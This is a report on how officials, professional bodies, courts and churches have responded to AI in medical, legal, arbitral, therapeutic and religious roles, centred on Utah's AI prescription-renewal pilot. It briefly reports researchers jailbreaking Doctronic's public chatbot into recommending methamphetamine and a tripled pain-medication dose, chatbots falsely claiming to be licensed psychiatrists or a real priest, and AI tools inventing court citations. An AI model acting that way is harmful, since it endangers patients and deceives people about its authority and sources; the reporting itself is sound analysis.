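The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. Reviewers who did not agree usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

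The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare points out, and the state has since started an independent review. Doctronic analysed the cases where its doctors and software disagreed, and rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office acknowledged there that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about convenience and help in other languages.

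Officials welcomed the overcaution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would be reasonable if the 87 overcautious cases are safe, but the 91% figure applies only to the software before tuning. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, calls this problem scope creep and has warned that a vendor may change a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

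### Why agreement is not the same as safety

Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient taking metformin for diabetes does not know that her kidneys are failing. She tells the software that she feels fine, and the pharmacy record shows regular refills. The software approves the renewal, a doctor reading the same answers approves it too, and the pilot counts this as an agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record can miss, including kidney tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes.

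The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar argument in a letter to the board on 25 June. It wrote that agreement rates cannot by themselves establish that a tool is safe to work alone, and asked for tests of whether the software misses clinically important problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A reviewer who sees "renew" on the screen may agree more often than one who decides before seeing the recommendation.

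Detecting rare harms takes far more patients than the early phases include. If one renewal in 100 caused serious harm, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 250 patients (0.99^250 ≈ 0.08). If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in all 1,250 patients of the first two phases. As long as a doctor checks each renewal in advance, a clean record reflects the doctor's checks as well as the software's decisions.

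The contract also sets no required level for the rates that Doctronic must measure. The state was stricter with Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and its more generous figure of 97% would both fall below those thresholds.

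None of this shows that the software is worse than ordinary care. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Many clinics approve refills in batches, with little individual review. A fair test would send the same patients to the software and to a typical clinic, and have independent doctors with full records judge both sets of decisions. The pilot has no such comparison group.

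Agreement on ordinary requests also doesn't show how the system handles patients who try to fool it. In March, security researchers announced that they had fooled the AI behind the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They got it to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, triple a dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, and they said the flaws persisted after they told Doctronic. But they had used the company's public chatbot, and the Utah system has separate safeguards. The state concluded that typical users were unlikely to come to harm and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled drugs. That seems right for blood-pressure tablets, which few people would lie to obtain.

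### What the state changed

On 6 May, two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the office proposed several changes to it in the memorandum.

Critics had complained that the software worked without medical records. The office considered requiring Doctronic either to retrieve a patient's record or to provide a free video visit with a clinician. It chose a softer rule, under which Doctronic recommends these steps and notes the reason if a patient declines. The office argued that other parts of the health system already work with less. Utah pharmacists, for example, can dispense an emergency refill from their own records without the prescriber's approval.

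The office also cited an estimate by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and feared that a strict rule would shut many of them out. That figure overstates the problem, since those patients could have taken the free video visit. The office conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

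It then turned to particular drugs, citing concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly:

- Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs should come off the list.
- Before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the software should ask about bleeding and pass any positive answer to a doctor. These patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits.
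- The software should never renew a short course of steroids by itself.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The office had defended the softer rule on records by arguing that the drugs most in need of up-to-date clinical data were already off the list. But in these proposals it wanted laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, so the clinicians were right on this point.

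The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms, better use of records and outside validation of the data. The slides do not name the drug, but it is presumably flecainide.

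### The board's allies and the federal regulator

The board spent its 18 June meeting on AI. According to the Utah Medical Board (2026) minutes, members heard from Boyd, two academic specialists and staff of the Federation of State Medical Boards. James Sutton, a physician assistant who had signed the April letter, said the discussion had started with "how do we do this" and not "should we do this". The chair, Alan Smith, asked whether the board had authority to propose a working group with the office. Boyd had set one up by the summer, and he told Fierce Healthcare that he wanted no sense of "infighting".

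The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective. The 11 organisations that wrote to the Federation on 30 July, led by Public Citizen, wanted medical boards to oppose such systems altogether until regulators had reviewed their legality and safety. They proposed that every renewal remain attributable to a clinician who has considered the patient's circumstances. They also wanted companies to tell patients how much a doctor had reviewed and to avoid phrases such as "AI doctor".

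A staff member of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the Utah board that the Federation had written nothing for AI that acts alone. The workgroup it announced in May is meant to fill that gap with a report and recommendations or model guidelines for boards. It will study sandboxes, services that sell AI care directly to patients, and the standard of care that should apply to an AI tool. The Federation gave no deadline in its announcement, and no board will have to adopt the result.

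The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have done more. It requires proof that many medical devices are safe and effective before they go on sale, and a Utah waiver cannot lift a federal requirement. But the agency has indicated that autonomous prescribing is outside its scope, according to Deseret News (2026). Some legal scholars disagree. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, called the FDA's silence on such a novel device "quite stunning". In July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

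### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme while the argument continued. On 5 October it announced outside evaluators and further pilots, including one in physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's AI may now prescribe acne treatments to people who have never used them (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month, and the software can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

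| Pilot | Doctor approves in advance | Doctor reviews afterwards | Doctor samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion, psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
| Nolla, acne | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's in one respect. It covers first prescriptions, which require a diagnosis, rather than renewals, which continue a choice that a clinician once made. Acne is one of the safer conditions to try this on, since a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. The state gave Nolla's patients more protections than it had first given Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit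 its liability for harm from the AI's output, requires that the office see those terms before launch, and provides for outside auditors.

By 9 October Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and another company, August AI, had pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). The state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

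The second phase of Doctronic's pilot does not seem to have begun. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and neither the state nor the company appears to have announced a change since. The first phase was meant for 250 patients, so either few people signed up or officials were not ready to loosen the review. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review every case in that phase. Either the report is mistaken or the plan has become looser.

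The original 12 months ended in late October, so the pilot can continue only under an extension or a new agreement.

### What the objection achieved

The board affected deployment, because the state altered a product that patients were using. The evidence that the board caused the changes is strongest for the drug list, since the office cited board members' concerns when it proposed removing flecainide and adding the bleeding questions. The evidence is weaker for the liability terms, which the board had not mentioned in its letter. The office cited its own reading of the contract, and Mello had separately criticised the unclear lines of responsibility. Officials may also have extended the first phase because of the criticism, but they had always said that safety had to come first.

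The board's specific clinical warnings changed the pilot, but the board did not get a suspension, a veto or a promise that a doctor would always approve renewals. Officials could check a warning about flecainide, for example, against the medical evidence. The board's general claim that refills belong to licensed practitioners changed nothing. That claim was about who should have authority, and the legislature had already decided that when it let the office waive the rule.

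The board may have more influence over the permanent law. On 24 November the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft separates AI that waits for a clinician's decision, AI that acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and AI that treats patients "without meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, Doctronic's second and third phases would have no meaningful review. The company behind a system would be held responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

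The office calls the draft "not set in stone". Its slides for the board include a bolder long-term model that would license AI much as states license physicians, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework, arguing that medicine standardised training to protect patients from unproven practitioners. The American Medical Association rejects licensing AI, but in Utah the legislature will decide.

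## Cases from courts, arbitration, therapy and churches

Utah's medical board could object to an AI system but had no power to stop it. Judges control who speaks in their courtrooms, so they have usually been able to remove AI from roles that people normally fill. Arbitration bodies, therapists' associations and churches have had less control, because the people using the AI were not always under their authority.

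### A dead man speaks at a sentencing

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Before sentencing, a victim's family may describe how the crime has affected them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to find her own words but kept hearing what her brother would say. She wrote a script and used AI to make a video of Pelkey's likeness speaking it.

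She played the video in court on 1 May 2025. The likeness said it was an AI recreation made from Pelkey's picture and voice. It then spoke words of forgiveness to Horcasitas and said that the two men could have been friends in another life.

Nobody objected at the hearing. The family's lawyer had hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*. The defence lawyer told reporters he had received no advance notice of the AI video, according to KVIA. Judge Todd Lang told the family "I loved that AI", called the forgiveness genuine, and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), though ABA Journal's *Likeness of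 man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the sentence was one year longer than prosecutors requested.

On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports the ground as "undue emotional weight", but that was the defendant's phrase, and the court's reason was narrower. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the likeness was unreliable because it presented what the sister imagined as coming directly from the victim. Telling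 the judge that AI had made the video did not fix this, because the likeness also called itself a true representation of Pelkey. The judges did not object to the real footage of him in the same video.

This is the argument from authenticity with legal force. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script aloud to the same judge at the new hearing. If she does, she will answer for it as her own belief about her brother, and the judge can weigh it as a sister's belief.

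The ruling is harder to defend on the question of harm. The likeness did not ask for a harsh sentence, and Lang said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". The appeal judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had played a role. One possibility is that showing a victim as vivid and forgiving makes his killer look worse.

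The court relied on the ordinary requirement that a sentence rest on reliable information, without needing a rule about AI. The decision took 17 months. The published opinion now binds Arizona's trial judges but not judges in other states.

### An avatar in a New York appeal court

On 26 March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer, appeared before five appeal judges in New York in an employment dispute, with permission to play a recorded video. The video showed an AI-generated young man addressing the court, and within seconds Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether he was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald answered that he had generated the man. She had the video turned off, told Dewald "I don't appreciate being misled", and let him make the argument himself.

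Neumeister's *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (2025) reports that Dewald apologised and said he had hoped the avatar would avoid his own mumbling and stumbling. He had first tried to make a likeness of himself but ran out of time. New York's highest court refused to hear the case in December 2025, in a one-line order without reasons (New York Court of Appeals, *Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co*, 2025).

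The judge objected to being misled, so it is unclear what she would have done if Dewald had asked in advance. A court could reasonably allow an avatar to read a script for a litigant who has trouble speaking, since the litigant would still be making the argument and the judges could still question him. Arizona's Supreme Court had begun using two AI avatars that same month to summarise its rulings for the public, and the court lists their names and purpose on its website.

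Daniel Shin, a researcher at William & Mary Law School, told Neumeister that lawyers were unlikely to try this because they could lose their licences. People without lawyers face no such threat, and courts seldom warn them. Bar discipline also doesn't apply when they file invented citations, but here that mattered little because the judge was in the room.

### Judges who withdrew their own orders

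In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing material that AI had made up. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had declined to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers told him that his opinion quoted statements their clients had never made. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the other errors in a letter to the judge, including quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited and misstated case outcomes. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges.

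The judges explained themselves in October, after Grassley demanded answers. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant. Both blamed the release of an early draft that had skipped the usual checks. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", which suggests that the two chambers, or someone advising them, worked on the replies together. Neither judge explained how an unchecked draft came to be issued in his name.

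Neals had already told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, and the intern's law school had banned it too. The bans failed because the intern ignored them and nobody checked the result. Neals has since put his rule in writing. Wingate's remedy was to have a second clerk review every draft and to attach printed copies of all cited cases. His approach looks more reliable, since it would also catch a human clerk's mistakes and does not depend on an intern's honesty. It is also hard to keep AI out of a judge's office altogether, as both judges mention that their citation-checking software now contains it.

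Law professors quoted in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* said neither judge was likely to face discipline. Grassley praised both judges for admitting their mistakes and, in a speech, asked the courts to write formal rules on AI use (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). Lawyers who signed similar documents without reading them have paid fines.

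On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's injunction against the Mississippi law and gave the case to another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes orders containing invented parties, invented quotations and a case that does not exist. The officials who lost under those orders waited more than a year for a remedy. A bill in New York's legislature would go further and make state judges who use AI recklessly subject to discipline (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026).

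Federal court officials are still working on guidance. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads their AI task force, said in September that it had prepared 30 recommendations and that more could follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The public knows the interim guidance of July 2025 only through a letter to Grassley, which makes it hard for a litigant to argue that a judge has departed from it.

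Thomas also described uses of AI that nobody seems to mind. People without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in his court last year. Their filings are often handwritten, and staff use AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. Three appeals courts use AI to check whether filings meet their formatting rules.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private person decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, began offering an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. It started with construction disputes in which both parties opted in and agreed to a decision based on documents, without a hearing. These disputes are a small part of the several hundred thousand cases the association handles each year.

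The system reads the documents and summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. The association built the system with a division of the consulting firm McKinsey and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

Other arbitration bodies had already written rules against delegation. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI or to let it replace their independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. In its 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, likewise tells arbitrators not to give up their power to decide. French law on domestic arbitration allows only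 a natural person to be an arbitrator.

The AAA's design satisfies the French rule, because a person signs. Whether it satisfies the Californian rule depends on whether that person makes an independent analysis before signing. An arbitrator who reads the file and forms a view before comparing it with the draft has done so, but one who starts from the draft and looks for mistakes probably has not. There is a financial incentive to take the second approach, because most of the saving disappears if the arbitrator repeats the AI's work.

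The guidelines bind arbitrators only where the parties or an institution adopt them, and here the parties have knowingly chosen the machine. Their consent answers much of the objection from authenticity, because two builders who agree to a cheaper process get what they asked for. A customer who pays for a named expert's judgment and secretly gets a chatbot's does have a complaint. A complaint of this kind reached a federal court in California in 2025, when John LaPaglia asked it to set aside an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to write it.

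Consent does less to ensure accountability. A party who loses in court can usually appeal by arguing that the judge got the law wrong. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for a short list of reasons, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for a plain legal mistake. The human reviewer may therefore be the last person able to catch an error. As in the experiments on mixed courts, the parties' satisfaction would not show whether the review was real. How often arbitrators change the drafts would be better evidence.

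### Illinois and the therapy apps

Therapists' associations have no authority over apps, so they turned to legislators. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the state passed in August 2025. The Act allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administration and, with the client's written consent, for support such as preparing notes. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions, detect emotions, or write treatment plans without their review and approval. The state's licensing department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

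The state's announcement listed protecting behavioural health workers' jobs among the law's benefits, alongside protecting patients. Protecting jobs clearly fits Abbott's account of professions competing for control over work. The concern for patients was also serious, since chatbots on popular platforms had been presenting themselves to users as licensed therapists.

| State law, 2025 | What it does about AI therapy | Maximum fine |
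|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Reserves therapy for licensed people, who may use AI only in support | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Bars companies from offering AI as professional mental health care or claiming that it can provide it | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots, with disclosure and limits on advertising and the sale of users' data | $2,500 per violation |

The companies responded quickly and in different ways. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot AI told people in Illinois who downloaded its therapy app, Ash, that the law had blocked it, and urged them to write to their legislators. Earkick stayed available but stopped calling its chatbot a therapist and described it as a self-care tool instead. Ash is the clearest case outside the courts of a rule changing how an AI product is deployed, because the company gave the law as its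 reason and the app behaved differently in Illinois. Earkick's new description may protect users from a false impression without changing what the chatbot says.

Slingshot complained that the Illinois Act had banned its app while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint was fair, because many people tell ChatGPT about their depression, yet the Act does not clearly cover it since it is not presented as therapy. A law that depends on how a product is marketed will most affect companies that openly build therapy products, including some of the companies most likely to hire clinicians and run trials. Even a successful trial would not help them in Illinois, because the Act has no exception for a chatbot that is shown to be safe.

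The Act also exempts religious counselling. An Illinois parish could therefore offer bereaved people a chatbot that does what a therapy company's chatbot may not, unless the church's own rules forbade it.

Some products were withdrawn for reasons other than these laws. Woebot, one of the best-known mental health chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, before Illinois acted. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

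### Accusing a chatbot of practising without a licence

The older route is to accuse the company of unlicensed practice under laws already in force. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", met several versions of it:

- In January 2023 its chief executive, Joshua Browder, planned to have AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. He cancelled after what he described as threats of prosecution from state bars.
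- A law firm in Illinois sued the company for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm could not show that it had suffered any harm.
- The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

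Only the bars' threats kept AI out of a courtroom, and they did so before anyone had proved anything. The planned stunt might well have broken the court's rules on electronic devices anyway. The Commission's order did not reserve any work for lawyers. It would still allow a company with good enough evidence to sell a robot lawyer, so it applies the argument from competence.

State officials have taken action over chatbots that claim to be clinicians. In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, whose platforms let users create and talk to characters, over chatbots presented as sources of mental health care. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its characters had told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI responds to such complaints by saying that its characters are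 fictional and that it tells users so. In late 2024, after families sued it over harm to their children, the company added warnings that characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" are not real professionals.

Pennsylvania has the easier argument because a false claim to a licence is unlawful even if the advice is good. In its suit against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon asks the court to go further and treat the legal help itself as the offence. A ruling for Nippon would matter far more than orders about false titles, since it would apply even to a chatbot openly presented as software.

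### A priest demoted, and a Jesus in a confessional

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, shown as a bearded man in a clerical collar. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest, absolved someone, and approved of baptising a baby in Gatorade. Within days the organisation removed the collar and the title. Its president, Christopher Check, wrote, "We won't say he's been laicized, because he never was a real priest!" The chatbot continued to answer questions under the name Justin.

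Check said his staff had made the character a priest to convey knowledge and authority and to show respect for the clergy. He attributed the change to users' concerns. Canon law already made Father Justin's absolutions void but provided no quick way to shut the chatbot down. None was needed, because complaints came from the organisation's own audience and donors, who understood a priest's role. Catholic Answers removed the chatbot's false claim to be a priest, much as Pennsylvania wants Character.AI to do with false claims to an office, but kept its function.

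From August to October 2024, the parish of St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, had a screen in a confessional booth where an AI likeness of Jesus answered visitors in about 100 languages. Researchers at the local university of applied sciences built it on an OpenAI model. This looks more provocative than the previous case, but the parish conceded less to AI. It approved the installation, called it an art project, and told visitors that it was not confession and that they should not disclose personal details.

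Visitors had about 900 conversations with the AI Jesus. Two-thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience, though people who felt something were probably more willing to fill in a form. Some visitors found the answers trite, and others called the project blasphemous. The installation closed on schedule, not because of the criticism. Marco Schmid, the theologian responsible, said afterwards that he would not install an AI Jesus permanently because the responsibility would be too great. No rule required him to reach that conclusion, which he drew from experience.

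Catholic AI companies have mostly avoided clerical characters since. The best known is Longbeard, whose Magisterium AI answers questions using a library of church documents, which it cites. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, that the main dangers for the Church were chatbots' false affection, forgery, and dependence on systems whose built-in worldview may differ from its own. He opposes bans, which he thinks would only push people to AI "that no one in the Church can see or shape". Sanders has a commercial interest in this view because he sells a Catholic alternative, and Longbeard has long sponsored Crux, the outlet that interviewed him. His prediction about bans is still plausible, given how many pastors use AI without any policy.

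A bishop's strongest power over such companies comes from the word "Catholic". Under canon 216, no undertaking may claim that name without the consent of the competent church authority. He has no such power over an app like Text With Jesus, which is made by a software company that doesn't need church approval.

In May 2026 the pope approved an AI commission of seven Vatican departments and academies, which will draft policy on AI use. Its president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, that "some decisions should never be delegated away from humans", and gave lethal force in war as an example. Sanders wants the Vatican to create a benchmark of how faithfully AI models represent Catholic teaching. This would give a church a new kind of power, closer to a consumer rating than to church law. Developers could ignore the benchmark with little consequence unless parishes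 and schools refused to buy models that scored badly.

### Contracts and conversations

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use reserve work for licence holders only in products that other businesses build on their models. When a tenant asks ChatGPT directly about an eviction notice, no lawyer reviews the answer, even though OpenAI writes the terms and controls the product.

OpenAI reworded its terms in late 2025, but ChatGPT's answers did not change. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and discuss their own test results. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. The terms still restrict tailored medical advice. Business customers who break them can lose access, but no profession can enforce them.

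Clinicians have had more influence as advisers. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health professionals to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that responses falling short of its standard had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set that standard and measured the results itself. Even so, this is a documented change in what a general chatbot writes to vulnerable people, and Illinois's law does not clearly require such a change.

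Religious leaders have also tried talking with AI developers. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. Its principles, such as transparency and responsibility, are so general that it is hard to name a product that breaks them. At a summit in Athens in May 2026, the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit W. Gong urged developers to make AI "as morally good as we make it powerful", Deseret News reported. Much of the discussion was about congregations' own policies. Evangelical and Jewish participants admired the Latter-day Saint Handbook but doubted that they could copy it, because nobody in their traditions can issue one rule for everybody.

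Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document the company uses to train its models, comes closer to showing that religious advice had an effect. It credits two Catholic clergymen among the outside people who commented on a draft. Religious advisers rarely get so close to the process that shapes a model's behaviour, but commenting on a draft is weak evidence of changing it, and readers cannot tell which sentences, if any, came from the clergymen.

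### How quickly the objections worked

| System | Who objected | Ground | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewald's avatar | The presiding judge | Non-disclosure | She stopped the video | Seconds |
| Father Justin | Catholic users | False claim to an office | He lost his collar and title | Days |
| AI-drafted federal orders | The parties' lawyers | Invented content | The judges withdrew them | Days |
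| DoNotPay in traffic court | State bars, by its founder's account | Unlicensed practice | He cancelled the plan | Weeks |
| Ash in Illinois | Lawmakers and social workers | Therapy reserved for licence holders | The company blocked access | Under two months |
| Pelkey's likeness | The defendant, on appeal | Unreliable attribution | The court vacated the sentence | 17 months |
| AI arbitrator | Nobody inside the process, since both parties opt in | Guidelines against delegation | A human signs, by design | Not applicable |
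| Lucerne's AI Jesus | Some visitors and critics | Blasphemy | Nothing before its planned end | Not applicable |

Objections got quick results when the objector controlled the venue or the deployer cared what the objector thought. Several objectors could also point to an undisputed fact: the man on the screen did not exist, Justin was not ordained, and the quotations were invented. When the objection was that a machine should not do the work even if it does it well, only a statute made a company leave.

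### What a collection of cases leaves out

These cases show how a rule can change a product. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because each became known through something unusual, such as a courtroom video that spread online or a company that protested.

News reports of companies withdrawing therapy chatbots from Illinois do not, on their own, show how well the state's law works. Suppose 100 companies consider offering one there. If 98 read the law and quietly drop the idea, and two withdraw with a public complaint, the law works almost perfectly. If 98 launch anyway under the label "wellness", and the same two withdraw and complain, it hardly works at all. Journalists would report two withdrawals in either case.

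Official records are incomplete. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that it had only anecdotal knowledge of judges acting on AI-tainted filings and did not track them systematically nationwide. Nobody counts AI-drafted orders whose citations are all correct, priests who use AI without their parishioners noticing, or arbitrators who use a chatbot without disclosing it.

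A researcher could get better evidence on therapy apps than on most of the other roles. Companies have to list their apps publicly, so the researcher could record which ones were available, and how companies described them, before and after August 2025 in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without a law like Illinois's. This would give a rate instead of two anecdotes, though it would miss the conversations people have with general chatbots.
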